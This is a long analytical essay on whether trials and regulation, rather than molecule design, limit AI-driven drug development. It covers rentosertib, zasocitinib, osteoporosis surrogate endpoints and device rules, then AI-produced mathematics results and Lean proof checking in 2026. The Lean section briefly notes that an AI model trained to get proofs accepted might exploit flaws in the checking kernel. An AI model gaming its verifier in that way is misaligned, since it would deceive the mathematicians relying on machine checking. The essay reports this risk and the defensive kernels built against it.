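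The secondary result that drew attention was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose (95 per cent interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 patients on placebo (interval −116.1 to 75.6). Existing drugs slow the loss of lung function but don't reverse it, so a true gain would be important.

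The trial was too small to establish a benefit. The two groups differed by about 119 millilitres, and the published intervals imply a range from roughly −10 to 250, which just includes no benefit. Single patients also had a large effect on the averages. Two had readings that differed by more than 600 millilitres between screening and the start of treatment, and an error of that size in one patient shifts the average of an 18-person group by about 33 millilitres. Insilico also ran the analysis without those two patients.

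A larger trial could settle the matter. In July 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a Phase III trial that will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Drug Target Review reports that all the patients will be in China. A separate Phase IIa trial in the United States is designed for 60 patients, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

| Stage | Time |
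|---|---|
| From target to chosen compound | About 18 months |
| Phase IIa, from first enrolment to last patient finishing | 14 months (June 2023 to August 2024) |
| From the end of Phase IIa to the announcement of Phase III | 23 months |
| Phase III, if recruitment again takes nine months | At least 21 months |

The wait between the two trials was longer than the search for the drug. Even if recruitment is quick, the last patient won't finish Phase III before about spring 2028, and Insilico would still have to analyse the results and apply for approval.

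AI design did not shorten the treatment period in Phase III. Nerandomilast, a competing drug from Boehringer Ingelheim, also had a 52-week Phase III trial, with 1,177 patients in 36 countries (AJMC, 2025).

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to the market. The Japanese drugmaker Takeda has tested it against Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, an existing drug that blocks the same immune protein, TYK2. After 16 weeks, 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14 per cent on Sotyktu. Zasocitinib also did better on every other main and secondary measure, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Takeda's Phase III results cover nearly 3,000 patients in all, and zasocitinib did better than another drug, Otezla, in an earlier trial, as Gardner (2026) reported in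 *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*.

The FDA is giving zasocitinib a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027. If it approves the drug, many people will probably call it the first AI-discovered drug to reach patients by the normal route, though others will disagree.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as AI. Nimbus Therapeutics, which sold zasocitinib to Takeda, developed it with the software company Schrödinger. Schrödinger's best-known tools use physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, though the company also uses machine learning. Zasocitinib can be included if AI means any heavily computational design, but there is good reason to leave it out if AI means a system that learned from data to propose new molecules. Scannell complains that people now stretch the term AI to cover fields such as computational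 chemistry, which drug companies have used for decades, including the decades in which their productivity collapsed.

Researchers already knew about zasocitinib's target, TYK2, so a computer didn't discover it on either definition. Sotyktu, another drug that targets TYK2, has been on sale since 2022. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computation can help produce a better molecule for a known target, but weak evidence that it can find new ways to treat disease.

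Two drugs that act on the same protein had very different results, so a better molecule evidently still helps some patients a great deal. This counts against the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, in which molecule design no longer matters. However, better design didn't remove the need for large trials.

### How much time can faster design save?

Amdahl's law gives a rough answer. By Insilico's figures, choosing a compound usually takes 30 to 48 months. Based on the averages given earlier, preparing for trials takes another 12 months, clinical development about 90 and FDA review 10, so a successful drug takes 142 to 160 months in total.

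| | If discovery usually takes 30 months | If it usually takes 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| Usual total | 142 months | 160 months |
| Discovery in 18 months | 130 months (8% shorter) | 130 months (19% shorter) |
| Instant discovery | 112 months (21% shorter) | 112 months (30% shorter) |

These averages come from different groups of drugs, so the totals are approximate. They still show why a company can halve its discovery time without patients noticing much difference. Getting a drug a year or two sooner matters to someone dying of lung disease, but delays elsewhere can cancel a gain that small.

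Delays elsewhere did grow in 2025. Trials became longer, partly because companies took longer to enrol patients, and the IQVIA Institute found that the gaps between successive trials grew by three months. Oncology trials recruited faster, but the average enrolment time still rose because these trials tend to be slow and made up a larger share of the total. The average therefore partly reflects which diseases companies are working on, and it could rise even if each kind of trial became faster.

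A higher success rate in Phase II would also save time, by reducing the number of failed attempts. Suppose a company tests one compound after another until one passes Phase II. At a success rate of 40 per cent it needs 2.5 attempts on average, and at 60 per cent it needs about 1.7. In the standard model of development, each attempt takes about five years from the choice of compound to the Phase II result. The higher rate would bring the first success forward by about four years on average, without shortening any trial. The saving would be smaller for most companies, because they usually test several compounds at once.

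### Old tools and late results

The flat Phase II results fit the claim that human data limit drug development, but they fit other explanations too. The AI tools of the time may not have been good enough at biology, or companies may seldom have used them for it. Roland says the largest group of AI programmes in the IQVIA sample used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that researchers already knew. If people chose the targets in the usual way, the usual Phase II success rate is unsurprising, and we can learn little from it about whether AI could choose better targets.

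A fairer test would count only drugs whose targets AI identified. Rentosertib has had encouraging results in a small trial, and Verge's ALS drug has failed. These results are far too few to estimate a success rate.

The results so far also come from old tools. Rentosertib entered Phase IIa in June 2023, after Phase I trials, and Insilico Medicine says the project took 30 months to reach human testing. It must therefore have begun in 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. Jayatunga and colleagues likewise counted drugs that had entered trials by 2023. These results are a reasonable guide to what specialised drug-design software could do around 2020, but a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

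Nobody will be able to judge today's models by the same standard for years. If a company starts a project now, takes 18 months to choose a compound and then follows the standard schedule, it will get its Phase II result in mid-2033. Repurposing existing drugs could provide evidence sooner. If a company uses a model to identify a possible new use for a drug already known to be safe, it can often skip molecule design and Phase I. A 30-month Phase II trial that began today would produce results in 2029.

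## When is regulation the limit, and what would reform buy?

Regulators slow drug development mainly through the evidence they ask for. The FDA's final review takes about ten months of the twelve or thirteen years it takes to develop a drug, so even an instant decision would shorten the process by only about 7 per cent. Letting companies test a drug in fewer people, using a result they can measure sooner, can save years and hundreds of millions of dollars, but doctors then know less about the drug when it goes on sale.

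### Would better drugs make trials faster?

Teslo wrote her essay in reply to a February 2026 interview in which Amodei discussed clinical trials with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. She attributed to Amodei the suggestion that trials would take a year once AI designs better drugs. In the published transcript, however, Patel supposes a year for the sake of argument, while Amodei says that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". The figure is still close to Amodei's own view, since his 2024 essay allowed about a year from end to end for a drug that works really well.

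His reason is that most of today's drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge study to show that patients are better off with it. A drug with a large benefit needs a smaller study, and regulators approve it more readily.

Teslo answers that a trial's chance of success and its speed are separate. Only about 10 per cent of drugs that enter trials succeed, and better design could raise that figure a lot. But a company that is certain its drug works still has to find patients, treat them and wait for the results.

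She is right about certainty, but Amodei's argument depends on a third variable, the size of the drug's effect. When a trial counts bad outcomes such as deaths or fractures, statisticians can estimate how many they need to observe:

outcomes needed ≈ 42 / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the rate of bad outcomes among people on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. The 42 assumes two equal groups, the usual significance threshold and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. However confident the company is in its drug, a trial needs about 840 outcomes if the drug cuts the rate by 20 per cent. If the drug halves the rate, the trial needs only about 90, so it can be much smaller or finish much sooner.

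The amount of evidence a trial needs also depends on the comparison group. Suppose an existing medicine prevents half of all fractures and a new one prevents 60 per cent. A trial comparing the new drug with a placebo needs about 50 fractures to show a benefit. A trial against the existing medicine needs about 840, because the new drug prevents only a fifth of the fractures that remain.

A year may therefore be realistic for a very effective drug against a disease that harms patients quickly and has no good treatment. It is unrealistic for a modest improvement on a drug that already works, or for ageing, where the outcomes take decades to appear.

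The two disagree less about policy. Amodei told Patel that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up" with new drugs, and that regulators may not need every part of a system designed for medicines that barely work. He also thought that regulators in rich countries find it hard to stop something clearly better when it could make a lot of money. Teslo is less confident that this pressure will be enough, and expects trials to stay slow until they are reformed.

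### Where the time goes

The length of a trial has three main parts: waiting for the treatment to have an effect, recruiting patients and running the sites, and waiting for permission. The average of about 90 months for clinical development doesn't separate them, but individual trials give a rough idea of how long each takes.

Rentosertib's Phase IIa trial took 14 months, although each patient was on treatment for only 12 weeks. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) describes two prostate cancer trials with a similar gap. One followed patients with advanced cancer for a median of 12.8 months and took three years. The other followed patients with early cancer for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years. Across the three trials, the typical patient's treatment or follow-up lasted about a fifth to a half as long as the trial. Much of the rest is due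 to patients joining at different times.

Regulators can't make a drug act faster, so they can shorten the wait for its effects only by accepting a different measurement. They can shorten recruitment by accepting trials with fewer patients. If 100 hospitals each enrol two patients a month, recruiting 10,000 people takes 50 months and recruiting 2,000 takes ten. Other operational delays, such as shipping temperature-sensitive vials to hospitals in several states, would remain under almost any rules.

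Rule changes can shorten review more directly than any other part of the process, but the time review takes is easy to overestimate. In the 23 months between rentosertib's trials, for example, the company also had to analyse its results and plan a much larger study, so the regulator was responsible for only some of the gap.

### What urgency changed for COVID-19 vaccines

Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020. Large trials of the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines began in late July and showed efficacy in November. The FDA authorised both vaccines in December.

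| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| First volunteer to start of the large trials | About four months |
| Start of the large trials to evidence of efficacy | About three and a half months |
| Evidence of efficacy to authorisation | About a month |

The gaps between steps shrank most. Companies prepared each phase before the previous one had finished, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine three weeks after the company applied. The biological waits hardly changed. People still needed two doses several weeks apart, and the FDA wanted a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose, to look for side effects.

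The epidemic also made the trials faster. Infections were common, so the trials soon had enough of them. The vaccines also prevented nearly all symptomatic cases, and an effect that large can be detected after very few infections. This is the kind of case Amodei has in mind, and few chronic diseases resemble it.

Amodei thinks the COVID vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months instead of nine. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My vaccine crackpottery*, suggested speeding up the process by manufacturing at scale months earlier and running challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. Tens of thousands of people had offered to take part. According to Complex Systems' *The future of pandemic preparedness, with Joshua Morrison*, the first challenge studies took place in England in 2021, after the vaccines were already in use.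 According to the podcast, the delay was due to scientific readiness and timing as well as ethical debate, so permission was only part of the reason.

In a challenge trial, researchers don't have to wait for participants to catch the disease naturally. But the trial enrols few people, usually young and healthy, so it provides little evidence about rare side effects or about the elderly. The large trials had not begun two months after the first volunteer was injected, so approval by then would have meant relying on challenge results or antibody levels. That might have been worth the risk while thousands of people were dying every day, but it is harder to justify for a pill that healthy people will take for 20 years.

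Approval didn't end the delay either. Amodei reminded Patel that it took a year and a half to get the vaccine out to everyone.

### Good drugs that few companies want to test

Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, shows what happens when outcomes are rare. More than 10 million Americans have it, most of them women past the menopause, according to *Proxy Praxis*, a case study from the Institute for Progress think tank. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for the disease. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after the menopause, and their responses to a drug predict women's responses well. Teslo reports that 83.7 per cent of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent across all diseases.

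Teslo counts only two candidates in late-stage development, though one would expect such a field to attract many companies. She blames the size of the trials, which typically need 10,000 to 16,000 participants, take three to five years, and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

The formula above shows why. Suppose 2 per cent of patients on existing treatment break a bone each year, and a new drug cuts that by a fifth. A trial with 12,000 people, half on each treatment, would see about 216 fractures a year, so it would take almost four years to reach the 840 the formula requires.

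Better prediction would reduce Phase III spending much less than cheaper trials would. If AI could identify every failure in advance, companies would no longer pay for the 16 per cent of Phase III trials that fail, so their Phase III spending per successful drug would fall by 16 per cent. If each trial cost a fifth as much, that spending would fall by 80 per cent.

Trial costs may not be the whole explanation. Effective older drugs exist, but IFP notes that fewer than 15 per cent of patients who have had a fracture receive any treatment. Romosozumab, approved in 2019 after trials in more than 11,000 people, has had limited use because it is expensive, has to be injected and carries a warning about heart risks. Cheaper trials wouldn't solve those problems. But investors and developers told IFP that the cost of fracture trials was a deterrent. Miranda Toledano, who runs the small company Entera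 Bio, said it could not afford such a trial.

### Twelve years to change a measurement

Doctors have measured bone density since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial records it. Because it changes sooner than fractures accumulate, it is an obvious candidate for a surrogate endpoint, a marker measured early in place of the outcome that matters. In 2013 a group of academics founded the SABRE project to persuade the FDA to accept it as one.

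| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2013 | SABRE starts collecting data from past trials |
| 2018 | SABRE finishes combining the data and makes its first submission to the FDA |
| 2022 | The FDA accepts the full plan |
| March 2024 | The FDA undertakes to decide by January 2025 |
| July 2025 | The FDA lets Entera Bio use bone density in its own Phase III trial |
| December 2025 | The FDA accepts bone density for the whole field |

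The University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development* reports that the project analysed 52 randomised trials with more than 160,000 patients. It needed no new experiments, but the records belonged to many companies, and some had changed hands in mergers. The researchers first had to find out who owned each dataset and then negotiate legal terms for using it. IFP reports that they did this alongside their ordinary jobs, on about $2 million over more than a decade, with some of the money coming from the National Dairy Council. Any company that funded the work would have helped its competitors as much as itself.

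Obtaining existing data took most of the first five years, and the FDA's process took most of the next seven. Neither delay came from a shortage of scientific ideas. One of the project's leaders said that simply hiring more staff to handle the data would have sped up the project.

SABRE tested the marker by comparing trials with one another. If drugs that raise bone density more also prevent more fractures, density is a useful substitute. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in fracture reduction explained by changes in density. At least one measure of density scored above 0.65 for spine fractures and for fractures elsewhere. Blood pressure, which regulators have long accepted as a surrogate for stroke, scores 0.58. The result for hip fractures was weaker because they are rarer.

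The relationship is also stronger when researchers measure hip density later. For all clinical fractures, R² is 0.46 at 12 months and 0.71 at 24 months, though both estimates have wide margins of error. Measuring later therefore gives better evidence but takes another year.

The FDA (2025) now lets companies measure the change in total hip bone density over 24 months, instead of fractures, in Phase III trials for post-menopausal women at risk of fracture. Since the FDA says fracture trials take two to five years, this shortens a trial by at most about three years and sometimes not at all.

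The larger saving is in people and money. Dennis Black, one of SABRE's leaders, estimated in Healio's *Endpoints beyond fracture promise to facilitate shorter trials, new osteoporosis research* (2021) that a trial could enrol 2,000 people for two to three years instead of 10,000 for five. IFP more optimistically estimates that a trial would need 500 to 1,000 patients, take less than 18 months and cost less than $100 million. The cost may be right, but a trial that uses the measure as the FDA accepted it would take at least 24 months, because each patient has to wait that long for the final scan.

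A surrogate can also mislead. In an earlier trial, fluoride raised bone density but failed to reduce fractures, because it changed the bone's chemistry and made it more brittle. IFP argues that fluoride was an exception and that today's animal tests would catch a similar drug. That is reassuring for drugs that work in familiar ways, but less so for a drug with a new mechanism, because the 52 trials can't show how density and fractures are related under a treatment that none of them tested. If AI finds such mechanisms, regulators will have more reason to check the surrogate against fractures.

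### Do shorter trials attract more research?

The osteoporosis case suggests that long trials deter companies, but one disease isn't enough to establish this. Budish and colleagues looked for the effect across cancers in a study later published in the *American Economic Review*. Cancer trials usually have to show that patients live longer, so they take longer when patients already survive for many years. The researchers matched survival records to a registry of trials from 1973 to 2011, covering 201 combinations of cancer type and stage.

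Cancers with longer survival had fewer trials. About 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread, roughly 10 per cent of whom survive for five years. Just over 6,000 enrolled patients whose cancer was confined to one place, roughly 70 per cent of whom survive that long. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. On average, cancers with a survival rate ten percentage points higher had 8.7 per cent fewer trials.

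Early cancers might be harder to research, or their patients might need new drugs less. To separate these explanations from the effect of trial length, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas. The FDA often accepts surrogate endpoints such as blood counts for these cancers, so researchers needn't wait for deaths. In their sample, surrogate endpoints supported 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers and 53 per cent for other cancers.

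Blood cancers had no shortage of trials for patients with long survival. They also had 112 per cent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. (Teslo describes this as more private investment, but the figure counts trials, including publicly funded ones.) The two groups differ in many other ways, but they had similar numbers of trials where patients survive only briefly and a surrogate endpoint saves little time, as one would expect if the length of trials explains the difference.

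From this comparison, Budish and colleagues roughly estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 per cent. They also estimated that American patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays. If osteoporosis responded in the same way, bringing treatments to market three years sooner would raise investment by roughly 20 to 85 per cent. That is a worthwhile gain, though the true response could be smaller because existing drugs for osteoporosis are cheaper than those for most cancers.

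Patents are part of the problem. A US patent generally lasts 20 years, and companies apply for it before trials begin, so each year of testing leaves one less year to sell the drug without competition. Existing law restores half a year for each year in trials, up to five years. Budish and colleagues consider starting the patent term when the drug reaches the market instead. This would make long trials more attractive to companies without reducing the evidence the trials produce, but patients would pay monopoly prices for longer.

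### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for devices

Reforms to medical device regulation sometimes come with a control group, which reforms to drug approval seldom have. The FDA puts devices into three classes by risk. A Class III device generally needs clinical evidence, and getting one approved costs a company $75 million on average. A Class II device usually has to be similar to one already on sale, and getting it approved costs about $24 million. Most Class I devices only need to be registered.

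Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared changes in device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with changes over the same period in similar types that it left alone. After a move from Class III to Class II, patent filings and submissions of new devices rose by 140 to 315 per cent relative to the comparison group. New firms accounted for much of the growth. Serious adverse events rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant.

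These percentages are large partly because the starting rates were low. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* cites an earlier version of the study, in which the average type of device went from one new product every two years to nearly three a year. He describes the results for adverse events as mixed and somewhat noisy, so the study doesn't rule out some harm.

When the FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I, serious adverse events fell. Rogers attributes this to lawsuits. Manufacturers of Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by pointing out that they had complied with the FDA's rules, but they lost that defence when their devices moved to Class I. Large companies, which have more to lose from a lawsuit, improved the most.

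The effect on innovation probably carries over in part to AI-designed drugs, since drug companies also respond to cost and delay. The safety findings are harder to transfer because the FDA chose devices it already understood, such as soft contact lenses. Rogers also estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II tends to worsen safety if it has been around for less than about 30 years, and a drug with a new mechanism has no such history of use.

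The first medical device of its kind spends about 34 per cent longer in approval than the next, according to research by Ariel Stern described in the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. The delay costs its maker about 7 per cent of expected lifetime revenue, which makes small companies less likely to go first. Stern suggests that regulators could reduce uncertainty by publishing guidance sooner, which wouldn't require them to accept weaker evidence.

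### Starting the first trial sooner

Under Australia's notification system, companies can start most early trials without a US-style application to the regulator, because the ethics committee reviews the science and the toxicology. The regulator can still inspect or stop a trial. Teslo says Australian sites can start giving patients the drug in about half the time, but this figure comes from informal interviews with people in the industry.

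The FDA's formal waiting period is only 30 days, so most of any time saved must come from preparing a simpler application. If preparation usually takes 12 months, halving it would shorten a successful drug's development by about 4 per cent and the five-year wait for the first substantial evidence from patients by 10 per cent. Early trials could also give AI developers more of the human data their models lack. Teslo therefore proposes an Australian-style system for most first trials in the United States, with exceptions for high-risk treatments such as new gene therapies.

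Other governments have also focused on how permission is granted. China's drug regulator announced in September 2025 that it would review some applications for trials of innovative drugs within 30 working days, half the standard time. In April 2025, the UK passed regulations that combine regulatory and ethical review in one application from April 2026. The US FDA announced vouchers in June 2025 intended to cut the final review of selected drugs to one or two months.

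These are targets for reviewers, so meeting them doesn't by itself show that patients get drugs sooner. China's change saves six weeks per application. A US voucher could save eight or nine months, or about 6 per cent of the total. Either could matter more if AI greatly increases the number of applications, because everyone waits longer when a regulator receives more than it can process.

### What the rules buy

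Merck spent 12 years on odanacatib, an osteoporosis drug, and tested it in more than 16,000 women. The drug met its efficacy targets, but a safety analysis then showed that it raised the risk of stroke, and Merck abandoned it. According to IFP, Merck had spent about $1.6 billion on it in today's money.

A small trial based on bone density might well have missed the problem. Suppose a drug raises the risk of stroke during a trial from 1 to 1.5 per cent. With 16,000 participants in two equal groups, one would expect about 80 strokes in the group not taking the drug and 120 in the group taking it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 participants, the expected numbers would be five and seven or eight, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Millions of people might then take the drug before anyone noticed the added risk.

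The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) makes the general case for keeping the standard of proof. It argues that a model's prediction, however sophisticated, is not evidence that a drug helps patients, and that the FDA should reward AI that produces better evidence but resist its use as "a shortcut around proof". It also accepts that the FDA can't force every AI-generated medicine through an old template.

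The rules also make companies collect data they might not otherwise collect. A large trial can show that a drug is useless or dangerous, and its results help competitors, so many companies would have little reason to pay for a trial if the law let them sell a drug based on a prediction. AI developers would then have fewer results from human trials to train on. Companies might still run some trials to persuade doctors and insurers, but they would choose which questions those trials addressed.

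This objection applies much more strongly to some reforms than to others. Making small early trials easier to start produces more human data, while approving drugs on less evidence can reduce the amount produced. Accepting bone density as a trial endpoint has some of both effects, because more companies may run trials, but each trial will reveal less about fractures and rare harms.

Regulators can try to recover the lost evidence by requiring companies to keep counting fractures and strokes after approval. This is difficult because once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to accept a placebo and the company isn't under much pressure to finish quickly.

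## What happened in fields that need neither experiments nor permission?

In 2026 mathematics and theoretical computer science sped up dramatically while drug development did not. The bottleneck argument predicts this, because if experiments and rules are what hold AI back in medicine, AI should get furthest in fields that need neither. A mathematician can test an idea without recruiting patients or applying to a regulator. But AI can also learn unusually easily in these fields, so its success there is weaker evidence about biology than it seems.

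### The record of 2026

In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns points in the plane. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Language models resolved far more famous problems within the next six months.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed. In September OpenAI used up to 10,000 AI agents to prove that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI had begun training the model behind the agents on 28 August. By 21 September it had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and the pace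 surprised the company's mathematicians. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger result that needs no outside force.

In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each involving three variables, can all be true at once. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments no longer hold.

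On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Anthropic had set Claude the same problem in August. Claude failed to prove it, but improved a bound on how many of the zeros obey the hypothesis (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). Nobody took a new measurement or changed a law between August and November. By November, mathematicians had better models, probably more computing power, and some newly published proofs to draw on. This strongly suggests that reasoning had been the binding constraint in this case.

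The bottleneck argument was right about which fields would move first, but hardly anyone predicted how fast they would move. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A group of forecasters with strong records gave a 10 per cent chance that, by the end of the year, anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes and Riemann.

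Famous problems are a selective measure because companies publicise successes more than failures. OpenAI's release of 6 October is more useful because it includes the number of problems attempted. The company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 per cent. That would mean the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it was given.

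Computing is cheap enough that a success rate of 6 per cent is no great handicap. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. This fits OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which puts the cost of finding ten earlier results at about $2,000 in total. At 6 per cent, a full solution takes about 17 attempts on average. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each solved problem costs between $1,700 and $17,000, and specialists had failed for years to solve many of them.

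### A table of records

The degree–diameter problem provides a longer series. It asks how many points a network can have if each point has a limited number of links and every point can be reached from every other within a set number of steps. Suppose each point has at most three links (the degree) and the limit is two steps (the diameter). A point then has at most three neighbours, and each of those leads to at most two more, so the network can have at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 points. A network with ten points exists, so ten is the maximum. For most larger combinations, mathematicians know only the largest network found so far.

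A public table lists the records for 126 combinations. DeBardeleben counted 192 replacements in 2026 up to 7 October, spread over 80 of the entries. That is an average of 2.4 per changed entry, so some records set in 2026 were replaced later the same year.

His chart shows an abrupt rise in 2026, but he warns that older updates are incompletely recorded and that the timing doesn't establish that AI caused the rise. People may also have paid more attention to the table once records began to fall. AI's role is documented in at least two cases. *New lower bounds for the degree/diameter problem* (2026) used an ordinary chatbot to help raise the record for 12 links and five steps by 18 per cent, from 29,621 points to 34,992, and the record for 16 links and five steps by 11 per cent. The new 12-link network is still less than a fifth the size of the simple upper limit. The series therefore measures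 how often records fall and is a poor guide to how close the problem is to being solved.

### Physics without a laboratory

Theoretical physicists also do most of their work without equipment. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked specialists for unpublished research calculations whose answers software could check. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3, and solved 46 without searching the web. Several of its answers seemed wrong at first, but the mistakes were in the specialists' solutions.

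Even so, AI agents had not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues point out that before anyone can do a calculation, somebody has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into something calculable. In their experience, agents asked to propose problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. Agents also aren't good at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard.

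They couldn't quantify these impressions, and other physicists may have had different experiences. The benchmark can't settle this either, because contributors were told to publish important results themselves instead of submitting them. Still, physics has not changed the way mathematics has, even though agents can do an expert's day of work for the price of a coffee.

### What became scarce next

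DeBardeleben calls this kind of change a "scarcity inversion". When machines make reasoning abundant, the scarce things are choosing worthwhile questions, getting access to the physical world, establishing which claims the evidence supports, and having institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. Mathematics needs hardly any physical access, so its main limits should be choosing questions and checking answers.

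The growing number of papers is putting pressure on checking. Monthly submissions to arXiv, where researchers in mathematics, physics and computing post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in the two years to September 2026, reaching 40,363. On 1 October the site limited each person to two submissions a month. It called the limit a stopgap in response to AI in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Total submissions still rose that month, to 42,152, because a limit on each person doesn't stop the total from rising if more people submit.

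STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its last two editions and 1,665 for the next one. With the same number of reviewers as before, each paper would get about half as much of their time. The committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author may now submit at most five papers, and each submission must include a video of an author explaining the work. The video is a sensible requirement because writing a paper is no longer evidence that a person understands it.

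Choosing questions has been less of a problem so far, because mathematicians already had thousands of precise questions that they agreed were worth answering. A model can work through these without judging which ones matter. If AI answers them all, someone will have to come up with more, and DeBardeleben cites one discouraging result on whether AI could do that. Pal and colleagues ran an idea-generating system for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, its new concepts stopped getting further from its starting point, although it kept finding new connections among concepts.

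### How far machine checking helps

Lean is a programming language in which one can write a proof precisely enough for a small program, called a kernel, to check every step. This removes much, but not all, of the work of refereeing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists four questions to ask about any such proof. The table gives the answers for the Riemann hypothesis, based on the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

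| Question | Who or what can answer it | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem people care about? | People who know Lean and the subject | Experts had already vetted the statement |
| Does the code compile? | A powerful enough computer | Yes, for dozens of people |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Comparison software | Two independent tools agreed |
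| Is the proof valid? | Kernels | Several accepted it |

The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 17 million lines, and volunteers certified it within a day. One independent kernel checked all of it in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Meanwhile, mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with some of them months earlier.

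People still have to check that the statement in Lean matches the intended theorem. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The version in the example is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and both sides are equal when a, b and c are all zero. An expert would spot this in two lines of code. Such errors are much harder to spot when the theorem uses concepts that nobody has yet added to Mathlib, the shared library that experts maintain. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, some of which nobody seems to have checked carefully.

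About 45 per cent of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code. For roughly 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed it did. By 10 October, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Xena traces the three withdrawals to a sign error in papers that had no Lean code, a kind of mistake Lean's kernel would catch.

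*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are also very effective at finding flaws in Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, so a model trained to get proofs accepted might learn to exploit one. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. Checking is also becoming more accessible. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers. Where good definitions exist, machine checking has largely relieved the shortage of people who can tell whether a proof is correct.

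### Correct but not understood

Relieving that shortage exposes another, which is people's time to read the proofs. Alpöge also tried to produce a version of the Riemann proof that people could read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that it passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at five minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take about ten working years.

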